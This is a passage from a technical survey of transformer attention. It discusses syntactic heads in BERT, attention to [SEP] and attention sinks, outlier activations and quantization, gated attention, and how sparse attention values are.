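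Limisiewicz and colleagues found weaker results in three languages that put the verb last. Averaged over relations, their chosen heads beat the fixed-distance baseline in Turkish and Japanese, but in Korean they scored 32.4% against the baseline's 41.8%. The researchers suggest that multilingual BERT had seen less text in these languages. Inconsistent annotation may also have lowered the Korean score, because the heads were chosen on one treebank and scored on another. Ravishankar and colleagues left Korean out of a similar comparison between treebanks because the annotations differ.

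Choosing the most-attended word also discards the rest of the attention map. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, set a stricter test: they had a language model write short programs that try to reproduce a head's whole map from the text. The programs could use grammatical analysis as well as position. The score divides the overlap between the real and predicted maps by their union:

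IoU = Σ min(αᵢⱼ, α̂ᵢⱼ) / Σ max(αᵢⱼ, α̂ᵢⱼ)

In the "proposal" example, a program that put all the attention on "rejected" would pick the right governor but score only 0.25 / 1.75, or 0.14, because the head gave most of its attention elsewhere. Of the four models Hayes and colleagues tested, BERT-base was the hardest to reproduce, and most of its heads scored low. The few good matches were mainly with programs based on position or grammar. The other three models were decoders, and many heads in at least one of them, GPT-2, attend mainly to the first token, a pattern that is easy to program. Even so, the low scores suggest that a label such as "direct object head" describes only part of what most labelled heads in BERT do.

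### Having a role and being used

Kovaleva and colleagues looked for heads in BERT-base that track meaning as well as grammar, then tested whether the model needed them. They used FrameNet, a database that labels the participants in a situation, such as the buyer, the seller and the goods in a sale. They kept 473 sentences of at most 12 tokens in which a participant was at least two tokens from the word that describes the situation, so that attention to the next or previous token could not produce the link. For each head, they took the largest attention weight between the linked tokens in each sentence and averaged these weights over all the sentences.

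Two heads stood out, with averages of 0.201 and 0.209. In "He was becoming agitated", both gave "he" a high weight when updating "agitated". Kovaleva and colleagues note that both averages are above the 99th percentile for all heads, but one or two of any 144 heads will always be above it. They also did not compare the results with a fixed-distance baseline or with unrelated words at the same distance. The evidence that these heads follow semantic roles is therefore much weaker than the evidence that head 8-10 follows direct objects.

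They then disabled each of the two heads in the fine-tuned models by making it attend equally to every token. Neither change lowered the score on any of the GLUE tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned BERT does not rely on this semantic information. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that these tasks don't need either head as long as all the others are working. Another head may carry the same information, or the tasks may be solvable without it.

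A head's role and its use are thus separate findings that need separate evidence. Clark and colleagues say they were looking for roles. They consider it an important fact about the model if a head has learned a grammatical relation, even if the head plays no part in some later task. Most research on grammar in transformers also studies only roles. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 papers and found that 81% used only observational methods, which measure a model without changing it. Sixty-nine per cent covered only English, and 30% of all the results concerned BERT.

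The same problem affects probes. A probe that recovers parse trees shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) compared 32 models, including encoders, on BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other differs by a small error. A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. They trained three kinds of syntax probe on each model's token vectors. None of the probes' scores significantly predicted how well a model did on BLiMP overall, and the estimated relationship was zero for the probe inspired by Clark and colleagues.

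Their probes used token vectors, not attention maps, and a lack of correlation between models does not prove that any particular model doesn't use its parse. Still, the result means that a figure like 77% is weak evidence of how well a model handles grammar.

The most direct evidence on whether BERT needs syntactic attention comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained new copies of BERT-base with an extra term in the training objective, which penalised attention between grammatically linked words in some copies and rewarded it in others. The table gives averages over three training runs after 100,000 steps. A lower loss means better prediction of masked words, and guessing on BLiMP would score 0.50.

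| Attention between grammatically linked words | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising syntactic attention made BERT worse at grammar, but it kept about 70% of its lead over random guessing. Rewarding syntactic attention did not improve BERT's grammar and made it much worse elsewhere. In ordinary training, syntactic attention appeared abruptly and the score on BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, began to climb soon afterwards, which also suggests that syntactic attention supports grammatical ability. However, across ordinary runs with different random starts, models with more syntactic attention did not do better.

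Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop. That seems too strong given how much of the ability remained. The penalty also heavily affects neighbouring words, because many English dependencies link neighbours. They note that the penalty encourages the model to disregard how close a word is, so part of the damage may come from losing nearby context rather than grammar.

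*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) instead changed heads in an already trained model, Pythia 1B, which is a decoder. It studied sentences with a filler-gap dependency, such as "the proposal that the committee rejected", where the object appears far from its usual place after the verb. Multiplying the activations of three heads chosen for this construction by a factor above 1 improved accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap sentences, or left it unchanged where it was already near its maximum. It also improved results on HANS, a broader test of whether a model judges entailment by sentence structure or by shared words.

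## Why so much attention goes to the separator token

In layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base, [SEP] receives over thirty times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly across tokens, although it has no meaning of its own. Clark and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the uncased version of the model, which ignores capital letters, so this is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

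Clark and colleagues considered two explanations. Some heads might collect information about a whole segment in the [SEP] vector, where other heads can read it. Or attending to [SEP] may be a no-op, which lets a head add almost nothing to a token when the head's function does not apply. The softmax forces each token's attention weights to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add still has to attend to something. [SEP] is convenient because it appears in every input and pre-training never masks it.

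[SEP] probably doesn't store information about the words in its segment. To collect that information, heads would have to attend broadly over the segment when they update [SEP], but they give more than 90% of their attention to that [SEP] and the other one. This doesn't quite rule out storage, because the remaining attention could still carry a little information into [SEP] over several layers.

Heads with a known function fit the no-op explanation. In head 8-10, direct objects attend to their verbs, and words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. In "The committee rejected the new proposal", "proposal" would attend to "rejected", while "new" would attend to [SEP]. This evidence comes from looking at attention maps, not from a count over all heads. If the pattern holds generally, a head can give [SEP] most of its attention on average and still be useful for the few tokens its function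 applies to.

Clark and colleagues also computed the gradient of BERT's masked-word loss with respect to each attention weight, which estimates how much the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. From layer 5 on, where attention to [SEP] becomes high, the gradients for it become very small. The formula for a head's output suggests why. If gᵢ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output for token i, and f(xⱼ) is the vector that the head multiplies by the weight, then

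∂L/∂αᵢⱼ = gᵢ · f(xⱼ)

A short f(xⱼ) therefore makes the gradient small. But this derivative measures the effect of changing one attention weight while the others stay fixed, which can't happen in a softmax because the weights sum to 1. If [SEP] gets an extra 0.1, other tokens lose 0.1 in total, and losing their contributions may matter a good deal. The small gradients show that [SEP] itself adds little of use, but the share of attention it receives can still be important.

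### Measuring what [SEP] contributes

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the no-op explanation with their measure of a token's contribution, αᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖. Suppose a head updating "new" gives 0.6 of its attention to [SEP] and 0.1 to "proposal", and that their transformed vectors have lengths 0.5 and 4. The contributions are then

[SEP]: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30
"proposal": 0.1 × 4 = 0.40

"Proposal" adds more than [SEP] even though its attention weight is only a sixth as large. The numbers are invented, but real vector lengths can differ this much. In head 2-4, where they vary most, they range from 0.96 to 12.66.

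By this measure, [SEP], [CLS], full stops and commas generally contribute little in BERT-base, despite their large weights. For [SEP], weight and vector length have a rank correlation of −0.69, where −1 would mean that larger weights always go with shorter vectors. The correlation is weaker for [CLS] (−0.34) and for full stops and commas (−0.25), and close to zero for all other tokens (−0.06). The [SEP] correlation is calculated from about 35 million weights pooled across all 144 heads, so part of it may reflect differences between heads. However, heat maps of each head's averages also show larger weights alongside shorter vectors in most heads.

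Common words, like [SEP], tend to have short vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked BERT's vocabulary by frequency in the training text and averaged each word's attention weight and vector length over all heads. Frequency rank, where a higher number means a rarer word, had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length and only 0.06 with attention weight. Excluding special tokens, full stops and commas, the correlations are 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight. BERT thus plays down common words mainly by giving them shorter vectors, and much less by giving them less attention. Kobayashi and colleagues note that very common words are unlikely to help much in predicting masked ones.

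They also tested the measure on a model that translates German into English, comparing the results with word alignments made by people. For each English word, they chose the German word with either the largest attention weight or the largest contribution in the model's decoder. In the best layer, choosing by weight gave an error rate of 29.8%, while choosing by contribution gave 25.0%. Part of the difference came from the end-of-sentence token, which, like [SEP] in BERT, often had a large weight and a short vector.

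### Whether attention weights explain predictions

These measurements bear on a dispute that began with other kinds of model. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied text classifiers built from an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, and a single attention layer. They found that a word's attention weight agreed poorly with two other measures of its importance, a gradient and the change in the output when they left the word out. For many texts, they also found a very different set of weights that gave nearly the same prediction, so they argued that the weights don't explain the prediction.

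Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but objected to the second, because Jain and Wallace had overwritten the weights one text at a time without changing the parts of the model that compute them. An average film review in the data has 179 tokens, so they had 179 weights to adjust and only one score to preserve. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to reproduce the original predictions with different attention, which was harder but worked. On film reviews, one such model reached an F1 of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and the average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two models' attention weights was 0.41, out of a maximum of 0.69.

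To test whether the altered weights were as informative as the original ones, they fixed each set in a simpler classifier that processes every word without its context. On film reviews, this classifier scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to produce different ones. The original weights therefore contained some information about which words matter. On a dataset of anaemia diagnoses, however, the altered weights worked just as well.

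Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, or a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its prediction. Their results suggest that attention may be a plausible explanation but give reason to doubt that it is the only faithful one. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar position by changing the attention weights in trained classifiers. Larger weights tended to have larger effects on the prediction, but in many cases a ranking based on gradients predicted those effects better.

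Kobayashi and colleagues' results show one way attention weights can mislead in BERT. Ranking tokens by weight would often put [SEP] first in the middle layers, although [SEP] adds little to the heads' output. Taking vector length into account corrects this error but doesn't make the ranking a faithful explanation, because another head may cancel a long vector, or the vector may have no effect on the final prediction.

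### Attention sinks in generative models

Decoders have no [SEP] in ordinary text, but they show much the same pattern. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that above the first two layers, Llama-2-7B attends heavily to the first token, whatever it is. In passages of 4,096 tokens, more than half of the last token's attention often went to the first. Xiao and colleagues call such tokens attention sinks and attribute them to the softmax. The first token suits this role in a decoder because it is the only one that all the others can attend to. In BERT, every token can attend to all the others, so a token at the end can also act as a sink. Xiao and colleagues also found high attention to [SEP] in most layers of BERT-base.

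While trying to save memory, they discovered how much decoders depend on sinks. A model generating a long text can keep the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it kept only the last 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it kept the first four and the last 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning. The effect of dropping the first tokens varied between models. In Falcon-7B, it raised perplexity only from 12.12 to 17.90.

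A sink can add little to a head's output and still be essential, because the softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the sink, removing the sink multiplies every other weight by 1 / 0.4, or 2.5, so the head adds 2.5 times as much from the other tokens as it did in training. So the small gradients for [SEP] in BERT don't mean that one could delete [SEP] without consequences.

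### From the no-op to outliers

The same behaviour seems to cause a practical problem in BERT. A few numbers in its token vectors are far larger than the rest, which makes the vectors hard to store in 8-bit form, where each number can take only 256 values. If the numbers ran from 0 to 735, those values would be 2.9 apart, and anything below about 1.4 would be rounded to zero.

In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) looked for these outliers in a BERT-base model fine-tuned on MNLI. They counted values more than six standard deviations from the mean in the output of the feed-forward blocks in layers 10 and 11. More than 97% were at [SEP], full stops or commas, and they occurred in only a few of the 768 hidden dimensions.

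Their explanation starts from the fact that a softmax can't produce an exact zero. Suppose that a passage has 128 tokens and that a head is to leave only 1% of its attention for the 126 that are not [SEP]. If those tokens all have the same score, and each [SEP] has a score higher by s, then

126 / (2eˢ + 126) = 0.01,  so s = ln 6,237 ≈ 8.7

Cutting the remainder to 0.1% requires a gap of about 11.0, and cutting it to exactly zero would require an infinite gap. The layer normalises its vectors before the next layer computes these scores, so [SEP] stands out afterwards only if the feed-forward block produces very large values. Because the weights never reach zero, training keeps pushing these values up.

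Bondarenko and colleagues illustrate this with the third head in a layer, which gives nearly all its attention to separators and punctuation, which have small value vectors. They chose this head because the position with the most outliers, number 180 of 768, falls in the third block of 64. That is a weak reason, since every head in BERT takes all 768 numbers as input. The attention maps do show a no-op, but they don't establish that this head causes the outliers.

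Stronger evidence comes from changing the attention formula and training BERT again. Bondarenko and colleagues tried two changes. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

α′ = clip((ζ − γ)α + γ, 0, 1)

With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, any weight below about 0.029 becomes exactly zero. The second change adds a gate that multiplies a head's output for each token by a number between 0 and 1. The model computes this number from the token's vector. The gate resembles the switch ξ that researchers use to mask a head, except that the model learns to set it separately for every token. The table gives averages over two training runs.

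| BERT-base with | Perplexity | Largest activation | Perplexity in 8-bit form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 4.49 | 735 | 1,294 |
| Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 4.52 |
| Gated attention | 4.45 | 39.2 | 4.65 |

Both changes removed most of the outliers without making BERT worse at predicting masked words. The clipped softmax had to allow exact zeros to have this effect. Allowing only exact ones (ζ = 1.03, γ = 0) left the largest activation at 741. Setting γ to −0.003 left it at 688, probably because only weights below 0.003 then become zero, and the average weight in a 128-token passage is 0.008. These results fit the idea that the outliers come from heads that have no easy way to leave token representations unchanged.

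The clipped softmax did not carry over to OPT, a small decoder with 125 million parameters. It raised the 8-bit model's perplexity from 21.2 to 37.2, and Bondarenko and colleagues could not explain why. Gating instead lowered it to 16.0.

### Which changes remove the sink

If sinks arise only because weights must sum to 1, relaxing that rule should remove them. Xiao and colleagues tried this in a decoder with 160 million parameters by adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which works like an extra token with a key and value of zero. The model still relied on its first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 when it kept only recent tokens, 19.90 when it also kept the first token, and 18.01 when it also kept the first four. One possible reason is that the extra token's score is fixed at 0, so a head can give it a large weight only by making every other score very negative. Adding a learned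 token to the start of every training text worked better. The model still needed a sink, but the learned token served as one, and keeping it with the recent tokens was enough to bring perplexity down to 18.01.

Gates have been more effective. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, and compared several kinds of gate. Unless the table states otherwise, the gate acts on the head's output and depends on the token the head is updating.

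| Gate | Attention to first token (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate for every number in every head | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 |
| One number per head | 7.3 | 98 | 5.792 |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 |
| Same for every input | 36.4 | 471 | 5.917 |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 |

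This pattern is what we would expect if the no-op explanation is right. A gate removes the sink if it can switch off one head for one token. It is much less effective if it has to treat all heads alike, or if it depends on the token being attended to instead of the one being updated. A gate that can't go below 0.5 hardly affects the sink but still improves perplexity, so removing the sink can't account for all of the gated models' improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of it to the nonlinearity that the gate adds between the value and output matrices.

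Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, obtained similar results with decoders of 7 billion parameters. Adding a gate that depended on the current token's vector reduced the sink ratio, roughly the share of heads with a strong sink, from 46.0% to 4.5%. Gates that depended only on the token's position left it at 41.1%. They conclude that a sink is a learned substitute for a gate.

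Other experiments by Sun and colleagues show that decoders can have sinks without large outliers. Adding a normalisation step after each block reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 but left the sink ratio at 44.7%. Replacing normalisation with a simpler function that bounds each number separately reduced the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61.0%. The same may hold for BERT, but its layers normalise after adding each block's output, while these decoders normalise before the block, so BERT may behave differently.

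Sinks also depend on how much text precedes each prediction in training. When Sun and colleagues trained a model only on predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of preceding text, the sink ratio fell to 13.0% without worsening perplexity, even though the softmax was unchanged. They argue that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when only nearby words are useful. On this account, the sum-to-one rule makes sinks possible but isn't enough to produce them.

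*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) adds an explanation of how sinks may cause outlier activations during training. Many later tokens attend to the first one, so their gradients all pass back through its value vector, and this concentration of gradients may produce the outliers. In Pythia-410M, another decoder, a gate reduced the attention to the first token, the gradients through its value vector, and the outlier activations.

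*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) infers from the success of gates that any change that lets a head assign less attention removes the sink. Xiao and colleagues' experiment with the extra 1 in the softmax is a counterexample. The review is more convincing on the limits of the evidence, which covers only texts of up to 128,000 tokens and models of up to 15 billion parameters. At 128,000 tokens, Qiu and colleagues' gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a test of how well models use long texts, while the ordinary model scored 31.7. At 32,000 tokens, the length they had trained both models for, the scores were almost equal (79.8 and 79.5), so the sink seems to do little harm at lengths the model has been trained on.

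## How attention values are distributed and how many can be set to zero

A head that gives most of its attention to [SEP] leaves very little for the other tokens, so most of the values in its attention map are close to zero. Researchers call such a map sparse, and also use the word for several other properties of a model.

| What is sparse | What researchers count | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
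| Attention values, approximately | Values below a threshold, such as 0.001 | Ordinary attention |
| Attention values, exactly | Values equal to zero | A replacement for softmax, or a cut-off applied after it |
| Heads | Heads removed from the model | Head pruning |
| Weights | Parameters at or near zero | Pruning of weights, or training that shrinks them |

A model can have any of these properties without the others. Setting 80% of BERT's attention values to zero leaves all of its 110 million parameters in place, and a model that has lost half its heads may still spread its attention widely in the rest. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, measure two of them separately. For parameters, they count the share with an absolute value below a threshold. For attention, they count the share of a head's map below a threshold ε:

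sparsity(ε) = (number of values αᵢⱼ below ε) / n²

where n is the number of tokens. In a decoder, tokens can't attend to later ones, so by this formula almost half the map is zero before the model has learned anything. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (2026) counts only exact zeros and divides by the number of pairs of tokens that the decoder allows. Percentages from different papers are therefore often not comparable.

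Ordinary attention has no exact zeros because the exponential of any score is positive. A token whose score is 10 below the highest still gets about 0.000045 times the top token's weight. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) point out in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* that because the weights sum to 1, any weight on irrelevant tokens reduces the weight on relevant ones.

### How widely a head spreads its attention

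Entropy measures the spread of attention without a threshold. For token i in one head, it is

Hᵢ = −Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ln αᵢⱼ

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is 0 if one token gets all the attention and ln n if all n tokens get equal shares. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of tokens that would have the same entropy if they got equal attention. In the earlier example, "slept" gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to the three words of "the cat slept". Their entropy is 0.83 nats, which corresponds to equal attention over 2.3 tokens.

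Clark and colleagues computed the average entropy of every head in BERT-base. Some heads, especially in the lower layers, spread their attention very widely. They typically give no single word more than 10% of their attention, so their entropy is typically at least ln 10, or about 2.3 nats. Such a head adds roughly the same average of the input's value vectors to every token. In BERT-large, masking the heads with widely spread attention did little harm.

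Clark and colleagues also measured entropy for [CLS] alone. In most layers it was close to the average for all tokens, but in the last layer it was 3.89 nats, the same as attending equally to about 49 tokens. Most of their inputs were 128 tokens long, which gives a maximum of 4.85 nats. They attribute this broad attention to the next-sentence task, which relies on the final [CLS] vector.

The maximum entropy rises with the input length n, so raw entropies are hard to compare across lengths. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) uses a length-normalised version for this reason. Dividing by ln n, for example, turns the 3.89 nats into about 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1.

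Entropy also doesn't always show whether a single token dominates a head's attention. If a head gives half its attention to [SEP] and divides the rest equally among 127 other tokens, the entropy is 3.1 nats, the same as if it attended equally to 22.5 tokens. Entropy is still a useful guide to how much attention a model can do without. For a decoder generating text, *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) found a correlation of 0.85 across task categories between entropy and the share of attention scores needed to keep 95% of performance.

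### The shape of the distribution

Ji, Jain and colleagues (2021) published the most detailed study of attention values, *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers*. They examined the base-sized versions of BERT and RoBERTa, each with 144 heads, before and after fine-tuning. For every head, they plotted a histogram of each token's attention to all the others, on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁸ to 1.

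In most heads the histogram looks roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. The softmax formula makes this unsurprising. Taking the logarithm of an attention weight gives

ln αᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − ln Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

The last term is the same for every j, so the histogram of the logarithms is the histogram of the scores, shifted sideways. A lognormal distribution of attention values therefore means that the scores are roughly bell-shaped.

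In one head of pre-trained RoBERTa, 96% of tokens gave a weight below 10⁻⁸ to at least 90% of the input. In other heads, only some tokens concentrate their attention this much.

Ji and colleagues also counted how many of a token's largest attention values are needed to make up half of its total attention. The average was under ten in most heads, but over ten in seven of the twelve heads in RoBERTa's first layer. The number fell in deeper layers and rose again in the last two, and the pattern was similar in BERT. Attention is thus most concentrated in the middle layers, where BERT's heads attend heavily to [SEP].

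Ten tokens holding half the attention doesn't mean that the other tokens hold almost none. Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, derive how many tokens a lognormal head needs. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then in a long input the share of tokens needed to cover a fraction c of the attention is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(c) − σ)

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With σ = 1, half the attention takes 16% of the tokens, but 90% takes 61%. For ten tokens out of 128 to hold half the attention, σ would have to be about 1.4, and covering 90% would still take about 57 tokens. A head can look very concentrated by one count and quite diffuse by another.

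Ji and colleagues also found heads in which a few tokens have histograms unlike the rest. There are 18 such heads in pre-trained RoBERTa but only two in BERT, 3-10 and 5-5. In BERT the unusual tokens are [CLS] and [SEP]; in RoBERTa they are the equivalent special tokens, as well as punctuation marks and function words. The histograms describe how these tokens distribute their attention, not how much they receive. Special tokens concentrate their attention more than other tokens in some heads and less in others.

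### Setting small values to zero

To test whether the small values matter, Ji and colleagues replaced every attention value below a chosen threshold with zero and ran the models without further training. They tried different thresholds on SQuAD, SST-2 and predicting masked words in Wikipedia. They could set more than 80% of the values to zero while losing between 0.1% and 1.3% of the original score. Pre-trained BERT kept 99.9% of its performance on masked words with 87% of the values set to zero.

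RoBERTa's performance fell more on SST-2 than on SQuAD when the same percentage of attention values was set to zero. Input length may explain this, though Ji and colleagues attribute it to a difference in sensitivity between models. SST-2 consists of single sentences, while SQuAD uses longer passages. Removing 80% of the values leaves each token with about five others to attend to in a 25-token sentence, and about 60 in a 300-token passage.

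Neither the description of the method nor the pseudocode includes a step that rescales the remaining values to sum to 1. A head's output therefore loses exactly what the removed tokens would have added. Write p for the attention that remains, K for the average of the transformed vectors f(xⱼ) over the kept tokens and R for the average over the removed ones, both weighted by attention. The full output is pK + (1 − p)R, and an identity that Yang and Li use then gives the change in the output:

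without rescaling: −(1 − p)R
with rescaling: (1 − p)(K − R)

Leaving the remaining values unchanged works better if the removed vectors are short or cancel one another, while rescaling works better if the removed tokens would have added about the same as the kept ones. Either way, the change is small when p is close to 1. With a threshold of 0.001 and an input of 128 tokens, a token can lose at most about 12.7% of its attention, and only if 127 of its values are just under the threshold and the other value holds the rest.

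The experiment shows that fine-tuned models don't need their smallest attention values at inference. It doesn't show that models could be trained without those values. It also doesn't show that 80% of what the heads compute is unnecessary, because removing the smallest values preserves everything the heads take from the tokens they attend to most.

### Storing the remaining values in three bits

Ji and colleagues next asked how precisely the remaining values need to be represented. Quantization replaces each value with the nearest of a few fixed levels. With k bits there can be 2ᵏ levels, so three bits allow eight. Linear quantization divides the range from 0 to 1 into equal intervals and uses the middle of each as a level. Logarithmic quantization does the same on a logarithmic scale, so neighbouring levels differ by a constant factor.

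Removing attention values below 0.001 and quantizing the rest to three-bit logarithmic levels lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on SQuAD by 0.8% of its original value and BERT's by 1.5%. On SST-2, RoBERTa lost 0.7% with two bits. None of this required retraining. Without the 0.001 threshold, logarithmic levels gave much lower accuracy at two and three bits, but the threshold made almost no difference with linear levels.

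The reason is the range the levels have to cover. Zero has no logarithm, so without a threshold Ji and colleagues start the logarithmic scale at 10⁻¹⁰. Eight levels cover ten powers of ten, and each interval spans a factor of about 18. With a threshold of 0.001, one level represents zero and the other seven cover three powers of ten, so each interval spans a factor of 2.7. On a linear scale, the threshold shortens the range from 1 to 0.999, which changes the intervals by 0.1%.

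The table applies the three-bit methods to a row of ten invented attention values. (The printed pseudocode for logarithmic levels adds the threshold at a point where it needs the threshold's logarithm; these figures use the logarithm.)

| Original value | Threshold only | Linear | Logarithmic, no threshold | Logarithmic after threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.61 |
| 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
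| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.085 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.032 |
| 0.015 | 0.015 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.0044 |
| 0.0006 | 0 | 0 | 0.00075 | 0 |
| 0.0003 | 0 | 0 | 0.00075 | 0 |
| 0.00008 | 0 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| 0.00002 | 0 | 0 | 0.00004 | 0 |
| **Sum** | 0.999 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The threshold removes four of the ten values but only a thousandth of the attention. Without it, the three largest values fall on the same logarithmic level, because half the levels cover values too small to matter. Linear levels preserve the two largest values reasonably well but set the rest to zero, because the lowest interval extends to 0.125.

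With two bits, a threshold of 0.01 worked best. The three remaining levels then cover two powers of ten instead of three, so each interval is narrower. But if a token attends equally to 128 tokens, each gets an attention value of 0.0078, and this threshold would set them all to zero. The heads that spread their attention most widely would therefore contribute nothing for many tokens. The model remains accurate, which suggests that these heads matter little for the tasks, although Ji and colleagues did not examine them separately.

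They had expected the levels that best reproduce the original distribution to work best. Logarithmic levels match it more closely than linear ones, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.55 compared with 0.67. Adding the threshold raised the divergence for logarithmic levels to 0.58 but improved accuracy. The added mismatch is among values near zero, where it does little harm.

Ji and colleagues estimate that special hardware could save 80% of the arithmetic in computing attention matrices and up to 96% of the memory needed to store them. The arithmetic estimate looks optimistic because the method has to compute every score and apply the softmax before it can tell which values are below the threshold. It can therefore skip only the later step, in which the head multiplies the attention values by vectors.

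### Why the length of the input matters

The share of attention values below a fixed threshold such as 0.001 depends partly on input length. Equal attention gives each token 0.0078 in an input of 128 tokens and about 0.002 at BERT's limit of 512, both above the threshold. Beyond 1,000 tokens, equal attention would count as completely sparse because every value would be below 0.001. The attention values from any one token sum to 1, so at most 1,000 of them can be 0.001 or more. In an input of 128,000 tokens, at least 99.2% of the values must therefore be below 0.001, whatever the model has learned.

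The effect is already large at input lengths BERT can handle. Under Yang and Li's model, if a head's attention values follow a lognormal distribution and ten tokens receive half the attention, about 23% of the values would be below 0.001 in a 128-token input and about 68% in a 384-token input. That 68% would account for about 7% of the attention.

A sparsity percentage is hard to interpret without the threshold used to compute it. In *Mitigating Attention Localization in Small Scale*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained three small BERT models with four or eight layers and computed the sparsity of example attention maps from the deeper layers, on SQuAD inputs of at most 120 tokens. The averages were 90.6%, 89.1% and 91.8%. They do not state a threshold, so these averages can't be compared directly with the share that Ji and colleagues could remove, though the figures look close. If attention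 were spread equally over 120 tokens, each value would be about 0.0083, and sparsity would be 0% with a threshold of 0.001 and 100% with a threshold of 0.01.

Lee and colleagues regard concentrated attention as a defect of small models. They changed the attention formula to spread attention more widely, which lowered sparsity in the largest of their three models from 91.8% to 86.8%. That model's accuracy on SQuAD rose from 49.1% to 50.4%, and its GLUE average rose from 69.3 to 69.9. They trained each model only once, so gains this small could be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that sparser attention is better in itself.

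For larger decoders, Yang and Li counted the weights that are at least a tenth of the largest one instead of using a fixed threshold. They tested five language models on inputs from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. In each model, this count grew more slowly than the input in at least 96% of the heads they could assess. Heads with concentrated attention typically had between one and seven such weights. But when they used the distribution at 4,000 tokens to predict how many tokens would cover a given share of attention at 128,000, they were off by a factor of more than 1.5. In *AdaSplash*, Gonçalves, Treviso and Martins (2025) cite evidence that about 3% of the values, or nearly 4,000 tokens, hold over 96% of the attention in Llama-3-8B at 128,000 tokens.

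### Training models to produce exact zeros

Instead of cutting off small values afterwards, a model can use a function that produces zeros itself. Correia and colleagues replaced softmax with entmax, which turns the scores sⱼ into weights

pⱼ = max(0, (a − 1)sⱼ − τ)^(1/(a − 1))

The number τ acts as a threshold, and the function sets it separately for each token so that the weights sum to 1. The parameter a (written α in the original) controls how readily weights become zero. As a approaches 1, entmax becomes softmax, and at a = 2 it is a simpler function called sparsemax. In "the cat slept", where the scores for "slept" were 2 for "cat", 1 for "slept" and 0 for "the", the weights would be:

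| | cat | slept | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Entmax, a = 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Entmax, a = 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Entmax computes the cut-off from the scores, so the number of zeros can differ from token to token. Correia and colleagues let each head learn its own a, between 1 and 2, along with its other parameters. They trained translation models on four language pairs, with six layers of eight heads in the encoder. The models with learned a scored 0.1 to 0.9 BLEU higher than the softmax models on all four pairs, but trained at 75% of the speed.

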